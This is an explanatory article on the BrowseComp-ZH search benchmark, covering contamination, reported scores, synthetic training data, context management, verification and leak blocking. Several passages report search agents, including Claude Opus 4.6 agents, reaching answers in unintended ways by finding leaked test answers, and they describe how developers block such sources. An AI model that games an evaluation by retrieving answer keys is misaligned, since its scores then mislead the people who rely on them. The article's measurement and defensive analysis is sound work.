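Developers had trained o1 and the other models before Zhou and colleagues released the questions, so leaks can't explain the April 2025 scores, and o1's 29.1% must come from knowledge and guessing. Models learn a great deal from ordinary web pages about the films, paintings and historical figures in the questions.

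Guessing matters more when a model gets four attempts. The painting question asks for an unusual form of Chinese painting, few of which have names. A model that narrowed the answer to ten candidates and picked one at random each time would be right on 10% of attempts, but right at least once in four attempts 34% of the time. With four candidates, the figures are 25% and 68%. Kimi K2.6's 62.0% may include many such guesses.

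The fresh questions give a rough idea of how often models can guess an answer without knowing the key fact. The models scored below 2% on LiveBrowseComp, but DeepSeek V3.2 reached 10.3% on the Chinese half of EvoBrowseComp. DeepSeek published its report on V3.2 in December 2025, so the model can't have learned facts from 2026, though it may have had an advantage because it wrote the questions. Even 10% is well below what o1 scored on BrowseComp-ZH, so stored knowledge probably explains most of the closed-book success there. Stored knowledge and guessing are hard to separate completely, since a model that knows half the clues will guess better than one that knows none.

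Models trained after April 2025, including Kimi K2.6, may have been exposed to leaks. Nobody appears to have measured how much these contribute to BrowseComp-ZH scores.

### What the encryption can prevent

In the *BrowseComp-ZH* repository, the script that decrypts the questions prompts the user for a canary token, a distinctive marker string contained in the encrypted file. *BetterBench* (2024), a guide to good practice for AI tests, explains that encryption stops crawlers from collecting the test as ordinary text, as long as the file needs a key. Simple compression is not enough, because some crawlers unpack files automatically. It adds that developers can use a marker string to find and delete documents that contain it from their training data, and the makers of a test can check whether a model has learned the string.

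Neither measure protects a copy that someone has decrypted and posted without the marker. The *BrowseComp-ZH* paper prints the painting and drama questions with their answers, in Chinese and English, and *BrowseConf* reproduces another question. Software for running the test also makes decrypted copies easy to produce. MiroMind's *BrowseComp-ZH (Chinese)*, a guide to one agent framework, gives one command that downloads the set and saves it to a standard file, and another that saves detailed results for each question. If a developer posted the set or the results on a public site, crawlers could collect them. There seems to be no confirmed report of a complete readable copy online.

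An agent can also find leaked answers during the test, which raises scores with tools but not closed-book scores. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looked for such leaks on six sets of medical questions. It distinguished search results that point to a test's own files, pages that contain the question without its answer, and pages that contain both. On one old and widely copied set, an agent found pages with the answer for nearly a quarter of the questions. The researchers estimate that leaks raised scores by up to 4%.

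BrowseComp-ZH is newer and encrypted, so the effect is probably smaller. On the English BrowseComp, Anthropic found 11 cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 agents had reached answers in unintended ways. When it blocked the leaks and reran those questions, the agents still got eight right, so the overall score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%.

Leaks into training data are harder to detect, but the 24 answers that the LongCat developers corrected could help. If a model without tools often gives the original wrong answers, it has probably learned them from either the answer key or the annotators' mistaken sources.

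## Scores developers have reported since the first test

The highest published BrowseComp-ZH score appears to be 85.4%, about double the 42.9% that OpenAI's Deep Research scored in April 2025. Pang, Su and colleagues tested DeepSeek V4 Pro themselves and reported this score in *Glasseek* (2026). The highest score a developer has reported for its own system seems to be 84.4%, in MiroMind's *MiroThinker-1.7 & H1* (2026).

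Scores marked "copied" in the table below come from a comparison table by MiroMind or one on Wizwand, a site that collects test results. Neither comparison table includes the search set-up behind the scores. Huawei Cloud reports its own result in *SearchArt* (2026), and the AI company Apodex reports its own on a model page.

| Date | System | Score | Search set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | OpenAI Deep Research | 42.9% | Ordinary product interface |
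| 2025 | GPT-5 | 65.0% | Copied |
| By November 2025 | Tongyi DeepResearch | 46.7% | Copied |
| By November 2025 | MiroThinker-v1.0-72B | 55.6% | Copied |
| December 2025 | DeepSeek V3.2 | 65.0% | Copied |
| January 2026 | LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 | 69.0% | No context management, revised answer key |
| January 2026 | LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 | 77.7% | Context management, revised answer key |
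| February 2026 | Qwen3.5-397B | 70.3% | Copied |
| By March 2026 | Seed 2.0 Pro | 82.4% | Copied |
| March 2026 | MiroThinker-1.7 | 75.3% | Google search, 300 turns, up to five restarts, average of three attempts |
| March 2026 | MiroThinker-H1 | 84.4% | As above, with checks on steps and answers |
| July 2026 | SearchArt | 74.4% | One agent with context management |
| By August 2026 | Apodex-1.0-H | 84.1% | Team of agents with a final checker |
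| October 2026 | Glasseeker-9B | 64.0% | Google search, code tools, helper agents |
| October 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 85.4% | As above, run by outside researchers |

Most of the rise in scores came before April 2026. The best score rose by only one point between March and October, which is three questions and well within the margin of error. Scores may not be able to rise much further, because errors in the original answer key might limit even a perfect agent to about 92%, about 18 questions more than DeepSeek V4 Pro's score.

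Small models have also become much better. Pang and colleagues trained one with 4 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). It scored 42.9%, the same as Deep Research in the first test.

### Who still reports the test

Developers of the newest large models seem to have stopped using BrowseComp-ZH. Kimi K3, GLM 5.3, Qwen 3.8 Max and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash appear to have no published scores on it. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) includes all four in its comparison table, but its browsing test is the English BrowseComp, on which Kimi K3 scored 91.2%. LLM Reference, a site that tracks model scores, lists an October score of 92.1% for Kimi K3.1 Pro on the English test.

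Two companies that had reported high scores on BrowseComp-ZH have also switched to other tests. Meituan's model card for LongCat 2.0 gives results for the English BrowseComp and another search test, RWSearch, in its section on agents. In August, *Apodex 1.1* (2026) reported results on DeepSearchQA, a public search test, and its developers also wrote a private test of 41 search tasks.

Developers never reported scores for many models. AnotherWrapper, a site that compares model prices, listed 349 models in September 2026, but its *BrowseComp-ZH* page had scores for only 12. The test's main remaining users are researchers who train smaller agents or study training methods. Besides Pang and colleagues, *TrajLong* (2026) and *KnowGPO* (2026) used it in October.

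### How developers make practice questions

An agent needs many hard questions to practise on, and people write them slowly, so developers have language models write synthetic ones, usually by an automated form of reverse design. Alibaba's Tongyi DeepResearch is an early example. According to *CORE* (2026), it learned to search from synthetic data and has 30.5 billion parameters, of which it uses 3.3 billion for each token (a word or piece of a word).

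*SearchArt* describes one such process in detail. The process starts with obscure people, places or things from a graph of linked Wikipedia entries. The developers prefer entries with few links, since a model is less likely to know about them from its training. Entries with nothing interesting around them would make poor questions, so the developers also take random walks through the graph from each entry and keep the entries that lead to varied connections. They use quotas to keep popular subjects from dominating.

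A search agent then looks for more facts on the web, favouring uncommon ones. It records each fact's source and searches again where it finds a gap, such as a missing step in a series of events. The developers merge different names for the same thing and combine the results into one large graph.

Next, they cut out small pieces of the graph and rank them by difficulty. One part of the ranking considers whether the evidence is spread over many sources or concentrated in a few. The other considers the shape of the piece, including how far it extends from its starting point, how many branches it has and how closely its parts are connected. The last of these is the average number of links per item:

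*C* = (1 / |*V*|) × Σ deg(*v*)

Here |*V*| is the number of items and deg(*v*) is the number of links that item *v* has. The drama question would have eight items: the drama, its three leads, the husband, Huzhou, the gala and the year 1993. Seven links connect them, and each link counts once for each of the two items it joins, so the average is 14/8, or 1.75. If two of the leads had also attended the same drama school, the school and its two links would raise the average to 18/9, or 2. *SearchArt* treats questions with a higher average as harder, but an extra connection can give an agent another route to the answer.

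A language model turns the chosen pieces into questions. A baseline model tries each question first without tools and then with them, presumably to identify the easy ones. A stronger agent works through the questions too, and the developers select some of its recorded searches for training.

Other developers add their own checks. The *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* describes agents that look for a second valid answer. If they find one, the system adds more facts about the intended answer and rewrites the question. Zhou and colleagues removed questions with a second valid answer from BrowseComp-ZH. MiroMind replaces revealing names with vaguer descriptions and rejects a description if a language model can still identify the name from it.

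All of these methods produce questions much like those in BrowseComp-ZH. Pang and colleagues write the pattern as a formula. If *Cᵢ* is the set of things that fit clue *i*, and *t* is the answer, then each set must contain at least a minimum number of candidates, but

*C*₁ ∩ *C*₂ ∩ … ∩ *Cₘ* = {*t*}

so only the answer fits every clue, as in the painting question.

### How much the practice helps

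Pang and colleagues tested a 9-billion-parameter model, Qwen3.5-9B, before and after training, using the same search set-up both times. The original model scored 32.1% on BrowseComp-ZH. They first trained it to imitate successful searches on synthetic questions, then used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts questions and learns from whether it succeeds.

| Version | BrowseComp-ZH |
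|---|---|
| Original Qwen3.5-9B | 32.1% |
| After imitation | 59.5% |
| After imitation and ordinary reinforcement learning | 51.2% |
| The same, with long searches summarised | 55.7% |
| The same, with the weighting corrected | 64.0% |

Imitation accounts for 27.4 of the 31.9 points gained. Ordinary reinforcement learning made the model worse, which Pang and colleagues attribute to searches that exceeded the model's input limit. Summarising the searches recovered about half of the loss but split each search into pieces. The usual calculation then gave too much weight to short pieces and to searches with many pieces. Weighting each piece by its share of the whole search fixed this. The final version beat imitation alone by 4.5 points, too small a difference to be sure of with 289 questions.

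These gains could come from better searching or from practice with this type of question. The results suggest some of both, because training reduced errors on all four tests but most on the two BrowseComp sets. The fully trained model made 47% fewer errors than the original on BrowseComp-ZH and 53% fewer on the English BrowseComp. It made 39% fewer on GAIA, which has more varied tasks, and 22% fewer on xbench-DeepSearch, another Chinese search test. GAIA and xbench-DeepSearch are small, so their exact figures are uncertain.

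*SearchArt* started with a stronger model, Qwen3.5-27B, and training raised its score from 62.10% to 74.39%. The gain of 12.29 points, or about 36 questions, is well outside the margin of error. The final score matches 215 correct answers out of 289, but no whole number of correct answers gives the starting score (179 would be 61.94% and 180 would be 62.28%). The starting score could be an average over several runs or a figure from another report. If it came from another report, some of the gain could be due to a different search set-up.

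OpenSeeker is a search agent whose developers released all their training data. They reported a score of 48.4% after training on 11,700 examples, compared with 13.8% for a model trained on 147,000. This is evidence against the number of examples mattering most. It doesn't show that OpenSeeker's examples were better, because the two scores didn't come from training the same model. A stronger starting model, higher-quality recorded searches to imitate or a more generous step limit could each account for part of the 35-point gap. Separating these effects would require training the same model on each collection and testing both versions in the same way.

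Developers now build on much better models than they did in 2025, when QwQ-32B scored about 14% to 18% with search. Qwen3.5-27B scored 62.10% before Huawei trained it further. Beyond a certain size, extra parameters seem to add little. AnotherWrapper lists scores of 69.5%, 69.9% and 70.3% for Qwen3.5 models with 35, 122 and 397 billion parameters.

Agents can improve without searching more. MiroMind compared its 30-billion-parameter MiroThinker-1.7-mini with an earlier agent of the same size on five tests. The newer agent performed 16.7% better on average and used about 43% fewer rounds. MiroMind credits a training stage that taught the agent individual steps, such as planning a search or summarising its findings.

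### Searching beyond the input limit

Context management lets an agent continue past the model's input limit by summarising or discarding what it has already read.

LongCat does both. When its input passes 80,000 tokens, the model replaces the earlier search results with its own summary of them. If it reaches the turn limit without an answer, it discards everything and starts again from the original question.

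Each method has a weakness. On the drama question, a summary might keep the names of three actresses the agent had ruled out but omit why it ruled one of them out. If that reason was wrong, the agent may never reconsider her. A restart removes such mistakes, but it also removes any correct facts the agent had found, and the agent may make the same mistakes again.

On the English BrowseComp, the combined method usually beat either method alone and raised LongCat's accuracy from 55.8% to as much as 73.1%. The developers also trained the model on 15,000 examples of good summaries, which they say improved accuracy by about 3%. On BrowseComp-ZH, context management raised the score from 69.0% to 77.7%, or about 25 more correct answers, which is 28% of the questions the model had been getting wrong.

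Part of the gain comes from extra computing, because a restart is in effect another attempt. The gain is still fairer than one from reporting pass@4, because the agent restarts when it runs out of turns, not when someone tells it that its answer is wrong.

MiroThinker takes a simpler approach. It keeps all its reasoning and actions but only the last five search or page results. It can take up to 300 turns per attempt and restart up to five times, for a maximum of 1,800 turns per question. On the last attempt it has to give an answer, falling back on the best one it has found.

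Other developers set the limits differently. *Jais 3* (2026) describes an English test in which the agent discards its earlier searches at 95,000 tokens. Kimi K3.1 Pro summarised at 200,000 tokens and could take up to 500 steps. In the Beam tests, the software also reminds the model to answer before its turns run out, which could raise a score without improving the agent's searching.

### Checking each step and the whole chain

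MiroThinker-H1 adds two kinds of checking to MiroThinker-1.7. The first checks individual steps. A model tends to take whichever next step seems most likely, so on a hard question it may keep trying to confirm its first idea. The step check prompts it to consider and test alternatives before continuing. On the painting question, a good step check would make an agent that knew only the name 八破 look for other names before giving up on the art form.

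In the second check, the system gathers the whole chain of evidence for an answer and judges whether it is enough. If not, the agent has to fill the gaps or try again. At the end, the system chooses the answer with the most complete and reliable evidence.

This should suit reverse-designed questions, whose answers are easier to check than to find. *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* supports the idea with results from other models. Making an agent keep searching helped at first but eventually lowered its accuracy. Using a modest amount of computing to check answers helped raise scores by up to 20 points on tests such as BrowseComp.

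On BrowseComp-ZH, MiroThinker-H1 scored 9.1 points higher than MiroThinker-1.7. Both use the same underlying agent, so the checks and the extra computing together probably explain most of the difference. MiroMind tested the separate parts only on English questions.

MiroMind tested the step check on 295 BrowseComp questions that MiroThinker-1.7 often got wrong. The check alone raised accuracy from 32.1% to 58.5% and cut the average number of steps from 1,185 to 211. The fall in steps is strong evidence that the check made the search more efficient. The gain in accuracy is less certain, because some questions were probably chosen only because the model had been unlucky on them, and a new run would do better on those even without the check. If MiroMind took the 32.1% from the same runs it used to choose the questions, the comparison exaggerates the benefit.

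There is no similar test of the check on the whole chain. MiroThinker-H1 scored 14.2 points higher than MiroThinker-1.7 on the full English set. MiroMind cites that gain when discussing each of the two checks, but it can't be the effect of each check on its own.

More computing also raised MiroThinker-H1's score on the English set, from 85.9% with 16 times the computing to 88.2% with 64 times. MiroMind says 16 times is its default, which presumably applies to the 84.4% on BrowseComp-ZH. It is unclear how much the checks add beyond the extra tries without a comparison that gives MiroThinker-1.7 the same amount of computing for repeated attempts and takes its most common answer.

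Apodex uses a team of agents. Some search, others check, and a final checker reviews the collected evidence before the system answers. Apodex says it has used up to 150 agents and 15,000 steps on a single task. The team scored 84.1% on BrowseComp-ZH, only 3.5 points more than the company's small model, Apodex-1.0-mini. On the English set, the gap was 18.8 points.

The small gap on BrowseComp-ZH fits the idea that few of its remaining questions have a findable answer that matches the answer key. More checking can't improve the score on a question if the key is wrong.

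### Blocking pages that contain the answers

MiroMind stops every tool the agent uses from accessing known sources of leaks, such as dataset pages on the file-sharing site Hugging Face, and blocks new sites as it finds them. Apodex says it blocks sites that host test questions.

Pang and colleagues block Hugging Face dataset pages, repositories on the code-sharing site GitHub, and any web address that contains a test's name. They also filter search queries and results, and limit which files the agent can open. Blocking GitHub makes sense for BrowseComp-ZH because an agent that can run code could download the encrypted questions and the script that decrypts them.

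They also measured how much leaks had helped five other agents. Software flagged suspicious searches and page visits, and a language model confirmed that the retrieved text closely matched the question. The scores appear to be for the English BrowseComp.

| Agent | Runs with a leak | Accuracy before blocking | Accuracy after blocking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents-A1 | 11.2% | 63.4% | 58.3% |
| XYZ-Aquila-mini | 9.3% | 68.6% | 65.9% |
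| BigBang-V1 | 4.8% | 70.2% | 69.6% |
| Apodex-mini | 3.3% | 64.2% | 64.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 2.1% | 71.3% | 70.8% |

Blocking lowered the score by less than a point for three of the five. Many of the runs with leaks would have succeeded anyway. Even Agents-A1, which lost the most, still answered 46.5% of those questions correctly after the blocks. Leaks on this scale couldn't explain a rise from 42.9% to 85.4%, but a five-point effect could change the ranking of competing agents.

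Blocking by address and keyword would miss a blog post that discusses a question without naming the test, and it doesn't stop a model from using answers it learned in training.

### One model with two scores

DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 85.4% in the test by Pang and colleagues but 74.6% in *LiveBrowseComp* a few months earlier. The difference, about 31 questions, is larger than the gaps between most of the 2026 systems in the first table. The difference is wider on the English set, where the model scored 61.4% in *LiveBrowseComp* and 83.4% in the figure that Pang and colleagues took from DeepSeek.

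The search engine probably isn't the reason, because both teams say they used Google results from the same commercial service. But Pang and colleagues also let the agent run code and pass work to helper agents. The model may also have changed. *Apodex 1.1* includes a version called DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813, apparently from August, which a test in October could have used. Nobody has published the comparison needed to tell these explanations apart.

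A set-up that suits one model may not suit another. Qwen3.6-27B scored 52.1% in the tests by Pang and colleagues, ten points below the starting score that *SearchArt* gives for the older Qwen3.5-27B. GLM-5.2 scored 69.6%, below the 72.7% in MiroMind's table for GLM-5.0. The newer models probably did poorly because the tools or instructions were unfamiliar, though newer versions can also be worse at a particular task.

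Pang and colleagues report that their 9-billion-parameter agent scored 64.0%, beating Qwen3.6-27B in their set-up, but Qwen3.6-27B might have scored considerably higher in a set-up its developer had chosen.

Scores copied between reports also conflict. MiroMind and Pang and colleagues both list Gemini 3 Pro at 59.2% on the English BrowseComp, but on BrowseComp-ZH MiroMind lists 66.8% and Pang and colleagues list 60.2%. Both say they took such figures from other organisations' reports. *KnowGPO* reports finding no official reference for Gemini 3 Pro's scores. Pang and colleagues say their agent also beats Gemini 3 Pro, but it doesn't if the 66.8% figure is right.

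Model names can be misleading too. Wizwand lists DeepSeek V3.2 at 47.9% in November 2025, a month before DeepSeek published its report on the final version, so that score probably belongs to an experimental release. Wizwand's *Agentic Web Interaction on BrowseComp-ZH (test)* lists 53.6% for April 2026, and DeepSeek itself reported 65.0%. Anyone who wants to show an improvement over DeepSeek V3.2 can therefore choose from three scores that span 17 points. One agent can also have two names. Apodex (2026) lists MiroThinker-1.7's scores under the name Apodex-0.7, so the same agent could appear twice in a ranking.

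The answer key can also change a score by several points, and LongCat's revised key may do so. The number of attempts averaged and the choice of grader probably matter less.

*Jais 3* notes that its English BrowseComp scores aren't strictly comparable because the set-up differs between models. Most of the BrowseComp-ZH scores in the first table have the same problem. Differences in set-up alone can't explain a rise of more than 40 points, especially since Qwen3.5-9B doubled its score within a single set-up. But a five-point gap between two developers' reports is very weak evidence of which agent searches better.
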